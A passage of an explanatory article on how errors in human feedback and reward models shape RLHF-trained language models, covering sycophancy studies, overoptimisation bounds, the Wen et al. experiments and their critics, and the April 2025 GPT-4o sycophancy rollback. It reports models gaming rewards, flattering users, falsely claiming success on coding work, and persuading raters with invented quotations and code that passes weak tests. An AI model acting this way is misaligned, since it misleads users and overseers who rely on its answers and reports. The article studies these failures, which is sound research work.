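Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The rise from 12.5% to 24.6% in the researchers' figures is uncertain because it rests on at most about 60 answers per style. It may also partly reflect length, since cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The gap between the two groups is harder to explain away, because crowdworkers found errors in assertive answers at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate.

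Missed errors matter less if raters still judge overall quality well. But quality ratings from a separate group correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since good answers may also sound more confident. In an earlier round of the study, factual errors lowered the quality rating much less than refusals did.

The length and confidence figures come from 2023, when models wrote worse and made cruder mistakes. They show that these biases can occur, but not how large they are among raters of current models.

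### Answers that agree with the user

Researchers have studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, more closely. In 2025 it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice when the others stayed the same.

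Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though they also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raising that chance from 50% to 56% is equivalent to adding 0.24 to the answer's reward, which is about the same as the effect of length in WebGPT. A bias of that size reverses the ranking of two answers only when their true rewards differ by less than 0.24.

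Sharma and colleagues also tested raters on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that explained the user's mistake and one that agreed with it persuasively. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. It scored the falsehood above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers had picked each falsehood as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, which made the test severe.

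Agreeing with a user who is right is no fault, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account in the most recent measurement, from Meta. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. They applied it to HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers play the part of the user; Chatbot Arena, a site where real users vote on answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, with annotators from five countries:

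| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Chosen answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, both answers were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that raters generally reward flattery. Much of the preference for agreement appears in cases where agreeing is right. But in Chatbot Arena, this preference was strongest for invalid claims about morality and relationships, where users most need correcting. The analysis doesn't control for other qualities, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better written.

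Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Shapira and colleagues also prove when such a bias enters the reward, assuming that the Bradley–Terry formula is correct and data is unlimited. For every pair in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. The learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average of these logarithms is positive.

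A majority for the agreeing answers isn't enough. Suppose raters compare ten of them with the same correction. Nine win 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins 1% of the time. The agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average is

0.9 × ln(60/40) + 0.1 × ln(1/99) ≈ −0.09

so the reward slightly favours correction on average.

Researchers tested publicly available reward models on many factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that accepted a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. The corrections usually received a higher average score, but the answers that accepted the false belief scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

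### How wrong a model of raters can be

Developers could correct for a bias if they knew its size, but they will never know it exactly. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a slightly wrong model of people can lead to a badly wrong reward. They study demonstrations, in which a person performs the task and software infers the reward from that person's actions.

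One negative result covers actions that vary continuously, like the position of a dial. For any set of observed actions and any model of people, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, yet whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half of the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards, so it has no limit if possible rewards can be arbitrarily far apart.

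If a thermostat could be set in infinitely fine steps, people who like a cold room might enter exactly 21.37 °C more often than any other single value. This quirk would hardly change the overall pattern of their choices, because it affects such a tiny part of the dial. But software that observed a setting of 21.37 °C would wrongly infer that the person likes warmth.

Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely, because the quirk has to fall exactly where the data is. Their positive result rules it out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the unknown number in the reward rises, an action that people have begun to choose less often can't become more popular again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

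average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far people's actual choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, and is zero when they match. The constant c measures how strongly the evidence favours one reward over others. Halving the divergence halves the upper limit on the squared error.

The bound can be applied to the coding example by treating each comparison as an action with two options. Suppose developers know that the gap between the two pieces of work lies between −1 and 1, and the true gap is 1:

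| Value that raters wrongly add | Divergence | Largest error the bound allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.006 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.27 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

The bound is reassuring and nearly exact for a bias as small as the ones Sharma and colleagues measured, but it is uninformative for the bias in the example, because no error in that range could exceed 2 anyway. Collecting more answers doesn't reduce the actual error in either case.

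Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the software's model of a person affect the learned reward, using small grids and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Their simulated people were short-sighted, misjudged how the world works or were still learning the game. The researchers also recorded ten real players, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. In every test, the reward error fell as the model came closer to the person's behaviour. Each reward had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, whereas a chatbot's reward network has millions or billions, which leaves more room for error.

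### When irrational choices are informative

People's mistakes can even help software infer what they want, if it has an accurate model of those mistakes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver behind a slower car. A far-sighted driver changes lanes in the same way whether or not they care much about speed, so the manoeuvre doesn't show which is true. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the wrong side if they care about speed, and stays in lane if they don't.

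Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, in 20 small random environments. When the software was given the kind and degree of irrationality, it could infer the reward more accurately from seven of the eight kinds than from perfectly rational behaviour. When it was wrongly programmed to treat people as rational apart from random noise, its estimate of the reward could be worse than its starting guess. Giving it the kind of irrationality but not the exact degree still produced better estimates than treating people as rational.

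In the coding example, inference can do worse than a guess. Suppose the software starts with even odds that the honest work is better or worse than the failed work by 1. If 62 of 100 raters choose the failed work, software that treats raters as unbiased gives odds of about 26 billion to one that the failed work is better. But once the software corrects for the 1.5 bias, the same 62 choices are overwhelming evidence that the failed work is worse, because 92 raters would have chosen it if it were better.

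A wrong assumption about which options people considered can also reverse the learned reward. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging is all they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer a taste for bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In their simulations, some wrong assumptions did no harm on average, while the worst led the robot to infer the opposite of the person's true preferences. Showing raters both options in a comparison removes much of this problem, but a rater who ranks nine long answers may barely look at some of them.

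### Can behaviour separate values from mistakes?

All these corrections need information about people's mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can never supply it. Behaviour results from what people want and how they turn wants into choices, and many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. At least three explanations fit the 62% in the coding example:

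- Raters value a claim of success at 1.5 and choose accordingly.
- Raters place no value on the claim but mistake it for evidence of success.
- Raters want the opposite of what they seem to want and reliably choose what they dislike.

Each account predicts the same answer to every comparison, so more data cannot show which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do, does not solve this problem. The true account has to describe both people's values and their many biases. An account in which people value exactly what they choose needs no separate description of biases, because the reward can be inferred directly from the behaviour. It is therefore about as simple as the true account or simpler, and so is the opposite account, in which people always choose what they dislike.

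Developers don't have to infer what people want from behaviour alone. They could also assume that raters' choices reflect their values better when the raters know the relevant facts. Few people would reject this assumption. A developer could then tell raters that the tests failed and ask them to choose again. If the share choosing the failed work drops from 62% to 27%, the claim of success had misled them. If it stays at 62%, they value the claim itself. This approach is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that such assumptions have to come from outside the data.

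In practice, it matters how much developers have to assume about people's biases. Chan and colleagues' result is encouraging, because knowing the right kind of bias was useful even without knowing the exact amount. Less encouragingly, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

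The assumption about informed choices works well for false claims but badly for flattery, because a user may know that an answer flatters them and still prefer it. More facts would not settle whether that preference is a value or a weakness, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to decide in advance when agreement is appropriate.

### When every label is correct

A reward can also go wrong when raters make no mistakes at all. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, generated 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks and labelled them with the true reward. They then trained reward networks on the labels, and policies on either the learned or the true reward:

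| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards also scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so the failures came from the rewards rather than the training algorithm.

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the distance of the spoon in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward falls with the distance in either direction, but the network learned something closer to "the smaller d, the better":

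| Position of the spoon | True reward, −\|d\| | Learned reward, −d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

The two formulas rank every pair of positions in front of the face the same way. They differ only behind the head, and the policy then moves the spoon there. In the reaching task, good attempts happened to involve slightly faster movement, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

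Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the network rewards a feature that accompanies good behaviour without making it good. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped greatly in the reaching task but not in feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the network needs. When information about the food, a relevant input, was hidden from the reward network, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

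Developers can tell this failure from rater error by collecting comparisons in which the feature does not coincide with good behaviour. Anyone shown a spoon behind a patient's head would reject it, so a few such comparisons would correct the learned reward. In the coding example, raters given new comparisons of false claims with honest work would repeat their mistake until they could see the test results.

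Rating errors can be hard to distinguish from a network's wrong generalisation of correct ratings. Raters who prefer agreement only when the user is right have made no error, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a network trained on many such cases may learn to reward agreement in general. Adding comparisons in which the user is wrong would correct the network if the raters prefer the truth, but would make it worse if they share the user's belief.

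## What happens when a policy is trained on a flawed reward

A reward network can predict raters' choices well and still have serious flaws, because most of the behaviour raters compare doesn't expose them. Training makes these flaws matter more, because the algorithm searches for behaviour with the highest learned reward, and errors can raise that reward as much as real quality does. Inflated scores are therefore much more common in the behaviour it finds than in the behaviour raters judged.

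### Why the winning answer is overrated

The simplest way to use a learned reward is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and software keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Suppose the true rewards of the answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward adds an independent error with the same distribution. The learned rewards then have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. With 100 answers, the highest learned reward is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.5.

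Only part of that is quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for it, which for averages of zero is

expected true reward = learned reward × variance of true reward/(variance of true reward + variance of error)

The two variances are equal here, so the true gain is half of 3.5, or about 1.8. Choosing by the true reward would have gained 2.5. The winner's error averages about 1.8, compared with zero for a random answer, because the software favours answers that the flawed reward overrates.

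This kind of error wastes effort, but the true gain keeps rising as n grows. Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the learned reward is exact for 999 answers in 1,000, while the remaining one contains a strange phrase that adds an enormous bonus. If the bonuses vary much more than quality does, the answer with the largest bonus wins, and its average quality is no better than that of a random answer:

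| Answers to choose from | True gain, errors of equal spread | True gain, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 100 answers, the second reward works better than the first, since there is a 90% chance that none contains the phrase. With 10,000 answers, at least one almost certainly contains it, and the whole gain disappears.

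### When a limit on change fails

Developers usually limit how far training can move a policy from its starting point. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two policies behave identically:

KL = Σ P(answer) × ln(P(answer)/P₀(answer))

P₀ is an answer's probability under the starting policy, and P is its probability under the new one. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 answers. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward.

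Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose a policy raises its average learned reward by about 10 by giving answers with an error above some size t in a share 10/t of cases:

| Error size t | Share of such answers | KL if the chance of a larger error is 1/t³ | KL if that chance is e^(−t) |
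|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail in the third column, the policy can get the same learned reward with almost no KL divergence by using rarer and more extreme errors. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so the true reward hardly changes. With the light tail in the last column, the KL divergence stays near 10.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty eventually brings unlimited true gains if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and true reward has no upper limit. They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03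 in learned reward.

But errors are probably not independent of quality. In an example adapted from the paper, answers within one standard deviation of average quality get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get exact scores. These errors are light-tailed and average zero, but with enough answers to choose from, the highest scores all go to mediocre answers with large positive errors. The true gain therefore can't exceed 1. Raters could produce this pattern if they recognised excellent and terrible work but guessed about everything in between.

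### Why a good fit to the data isn't enough

In the example of the strange phrase, the learned reward ranks about 99.9% of random pairs correctly, so a developer who tested it on new answers from the same model would have little reason to worry. Lukas Fluri and colleagues have proved more generally that a reward can be accurate on its training data and still produce a poor policy.

A simple bound shows what accuracy does guarantee. Best-of-n sampling can make any answer at most n times as likely as before, so it can multiply the average size of the error by at most n:

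average true reward ≥ average learned reward − n × average error size on the original answers

If the bonuses for the strange phrase average 20, the average error is 20/1,000 = 0.02. With 10 answers to choose from, the true reward is at most 0.2 below the learned one. With 1,000, the shortfall could be 20, which makes the bound useless. For other training methods, n is the largest factor by which training raises any answer's probability, and reinforcement learning can make that factor very large.

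Comparisons therefore have to cover the behaviour that training will produce, and in the 2017 experiment they didn't do so for the Pong agent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 proof that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour. A pessimistic method marks down behaviour whose reward is uncertain.

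### How true reward rises and falls

Researchers call the decline in true reward under continued training overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models, and it also supplied the "true" reward of every policy trained on those. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

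true gain from best-of-n = d(a − b × d)

true gain from reinforcement learning = d(a − b × ln d)

The number a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly errors overtake it. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest true gain of 0.8 at d = 2 and falls back to zero at d = 4. The learned reward keeps rising during this fall, so it doesn't show the decline. The researchers chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

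Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. These models belong to the GPT-3 generation, so the exact numbers are out of date, but later work has found a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

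The 2026 study by Aouad and colleagues measured how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and the learned rewards came from models with 0.6 to 4 billion. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that

true gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here, s is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With s = 1 and p = 1%, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.3, and 300,000 allow at most 4.2. Having 500 times as many comparisons therefore less than doubles the limit, and moving the policy further can't raise it once K exceeds the logarithm.

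Their experiments covered the same range, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, even when random errors reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest model, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The researchers also used the 70-billion-parameter model to find the best stopping point for each reward. Developers who only have the learned reward can't locate that point.

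Neither experiment included human mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton call this their main limitation, because the difference between what raters choose and what people want is another source of overoptimisation.

### How a slight bias becomes a habit

The coding agent from the discussion of systematic errors shows what a rater's mistake can add. Raters there chose failed work with a false claim of success over honest partial work 62% of the time, so the learned reward favoured it by 0.5. Shapira and colleagues analysed how training amplifies such a gap. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(k × reward), where k is the strength of optimisation. If there are only two kinds of work,

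new odds of a false claim = old odds × e^(k × 0.5)

Suppose the agent originally makes false claims 10% of the time. Honest work has a true reward of 3 and failed work has a true reward of 2:

| Strength of optimisation, k | False claims | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.90 |
| 1 | 15% | 2.85 |
| 4 | 45% | 2.55 |
| 10 | 94% | 2.06 |

Raters who prefer the false claim only 62% of the time can thus produce an agent that makes it 94% of the time. If the agent never made false claims before training, it would stay honest under this formula, because there would be no false claims to amplify.

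Stronger optimisation can also reverse which behaviour training favours. Suppose every answer that corrects a user's false belief scores 1. Of the answers that agree with the user, 99% score 0 and 1% are charming enough to score 5. Corrections score higher on average, and at k = 1 training lowers the odds of agreement by 9%. At k = 2, training multiplies those odds by 30, because it strongly favours the few charming answers. Comparing average scores can therefore miss a bias that appears only under stronger optimisation.

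Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer. They split the questions into those where a reward model scored agreement higher and those where it scored correction higher. As they selected from more answers, agreement rose in the first group and fell in the second. A model trained by reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often than it had before that training.

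### Do trained models mislead human raters?

A policy might exploit errors in the reward network that people would notice at once. The problem is worse if people also prefer the bad answers, because then human evaluation can't reveal it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 7-billion-parameter models and 150 hours of human evaluation.

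In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. One version of the reward came from earlier human judgements of such arguments, and another from preferences on Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, the model solved a problem in Python. There were too few human judgements to fit a reward, so the model earned 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

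The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
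|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 43% → 59% | 41% → 48% | 31% → 46% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41% → 65% | 47% → 70% | 30% → 48% |

After training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more correct. In the first setting, raters did worse than chance. They weren't making less effort, since readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

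The raters' comments and the models' answers suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model's answers often supported one option and then switched to the other, which exposed its mistakes. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and raters found its invented quotations and statistics more convincing. The programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so students relied more on simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. This is an example, with real raters, of the deceptive inflation described earlier for partly visible behaviour.

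The programming result should be interpreted cautiously because the model never learned from human choices. Wen and colleagues chose the two-test reward after a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its results correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts. The reward imitates a hurried reviewer reasonably well, but any reward based on only two easy tests encourages programs that fail harder ones.

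### What the critics found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raise a more serious objection to the reading experiments. They inspected the code and found that the reward models were given the question, the options and the argument but not the passage, so the models could reward an argument only for sounding right.

The model being trained also received too little of each passage, because the software cut it to a small fraction of its length. When the critics checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, about 87% lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they repeated the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. It couldn't learn to answer correctly, so it could only improve at persuasion.

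Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. They gave the full passage to both Llama and the reward model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for Llama again, but kept the other changes, accuracy no longer fell but stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from providing the full passage.

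The replicators repeated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which may have affected the results, but they didn't retrain that model. Wen and colleagues defended the missing passages as a realistic imitation of raters who can't check everything, although their paper doesn't mention the omission.

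The human measurements still show that people approved more wrong answers from those particular models after training. The criticism undermines the claim that ordinary training produces this effect, and the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. Most plausibly, a model learns to persuade when the reward can't distinguish a correct answer from a convincing one and the model has no easier way to improve.

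*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar trade-off. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured, including unverified claims and literally true statements that give a false impression.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

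OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. The account gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so it doesn't show that the buttons alone would have caused the problem.

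Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their checks, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

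The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained to get more thumbs-ups will also do well in a trial that counts them. The testers judged by a different standard. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models has a section against sycophancy.

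By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. It promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the behaviour on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

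### What fresh comparisons and limits can fix

Fresh comparisons during training correct errors that raters can see. Once a policy starts using the strange phrase, raters reject those answers and the next reward network learns to score them lower. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers split the same total distance d into m equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the true gain increases by

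b × d × ln m

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight, so each further round helps less. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test. It also implies that new rounds don't recover the gain lost to ordinary random error.

New comparisons don't help when the rater is wrong. If raters can't see that the coding agent's work failed, they will prefer it in every round, and each new reward network will again score it 0.5 higher.

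Limiting how far training can change the policy reduces the harm from both kinds of error, but it also reduces the benefits of training. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The true reward depended on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty didn't raise it at a given distance. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

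The limit also has to refer to a fixed starting point. With k = 1, one round of training raises the coding agent's false claims from 10% to 15%. If developers then use each new policy as the starting point for the next round, the odds of a false claim grow by the same factor every time. After ten rounds, the agent makes false claims 94% of the time, the same rate as after a single round with k = 10.

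Developers who know about a bias can subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the coding example, developers would subtract 0.5 from the reward for every false claim, which keeps the rate of such claims at 10%. But the software would need a reliable way to detect false claims, and the problem arose because the raters couldn't detect them.

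## Helping raters with AI reviewers, tests and later outcomes

In the coding example, raters preferred failed work because they didn't run the code and believed the note that came with it. A colleague's review, a failed test or a user's complaint a week later would each have corrected them. AI models can now review code cheaply, but a rater who can't check the code may not be able to check a model's review either.

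### Is judging work easier than doing it?

Most of this help assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) stated this assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check.

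Leike and colleagues name an exception to the assumption that checking an answer is easier than finding it: a bare yes or no can take as much work to check as to find. For example, verifying that a program is secure requires doing the whole security analysis. Leike and colleagues think the assumption holds again if the answer comes with an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than writing one.

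They also propose recursive reward modelling, a way to extend human judgement in stages. People first train an agent on work they can judge. That agent then helps them judge harder work, and they use those judgements to train the next agent. The speaker in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a recorded talk, gives an example of such help. When a model points out a bug in a large code base, confirming the bug is much easier than finding it would have been.

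John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that this intuition comes from an unrepresentative set of problems. Computer scientists define the class NP as the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so checking is easy there by definition. Elsewhere, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiment, to whether checking is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate work to AI systems. Wentworth doubts that it is, because even household goods can have flaws that buyers never notice.

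Defenders reply that a customer can refuse any program that is too hard to check and ask for a simpler one. They add that checking only has to be easier than doing the task.

The first reply creates a problem in training, because raters who reject whatever they can't check push the agent towards work that is easy to check, like the needlessly long installation log. The second doesn't help a rater who runs out of time. The experts who graded professional work for GDPval took far less time than the work had taken, but they still often disagreed. Leike and colleagues may therefore be right about many tasks even if raters don't judge them accurately.

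### Written critiques

OpenAI tested AI reviewers on short summaries first. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) trained language models to criticise summaries by imitating human critics. People who saw the models' criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, and most of the flaws they reported came directly from the models. People with access to the criticisms also found 50% more of the flaws that humans had planted in deliberately misleading summaries.

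The models often seemed able to recognise that a summary was flawed without describing the flaw, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap closed as models got larger. A reviewer with this weakness leaves the rater unaware of problems it could have reported.

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. To know where the bugs were, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on these rankings with RLHF.

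CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported far more trivial or non-existent bugs than they did. When contractors edited its critiques, the resulting reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews by people alone.

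Invented bugs matter because they can make the better option look worse. Suppose one of two programs has a serious bug and the rater can't read code. The rater chooses the program that the critic hasn't faulted, and guesses if it has faulted both or neither. Let c be the chance that the critic reports the real bug and h the chance that it invents one in the sound program. Then

P(correct) = ½ + ½ × (c − h)

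With a critic that catches 60% of bugs and reports a false bug in 10% of correct programs, this rater is right 75% of the time. Accuracy is the same with a critic that catches 90% of bugs and reports a false bug in 40% of correct programs. But if the rater can recognise and dismiss half of the false bugs, accuracy rises to 78% with the first critic and 85% with the second. Thorough critics are more useful to raters who can check what they report. McAleese and colleagues adjusted how thorough CriticGPT was and found that longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

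They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its critique found a substantial fault in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

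McAleese and colleagues did not go on to train a coding model on the improved judgements, and they warned that critics might remove some human biases while adding new, consistent ones.

### When the assistant is wrong

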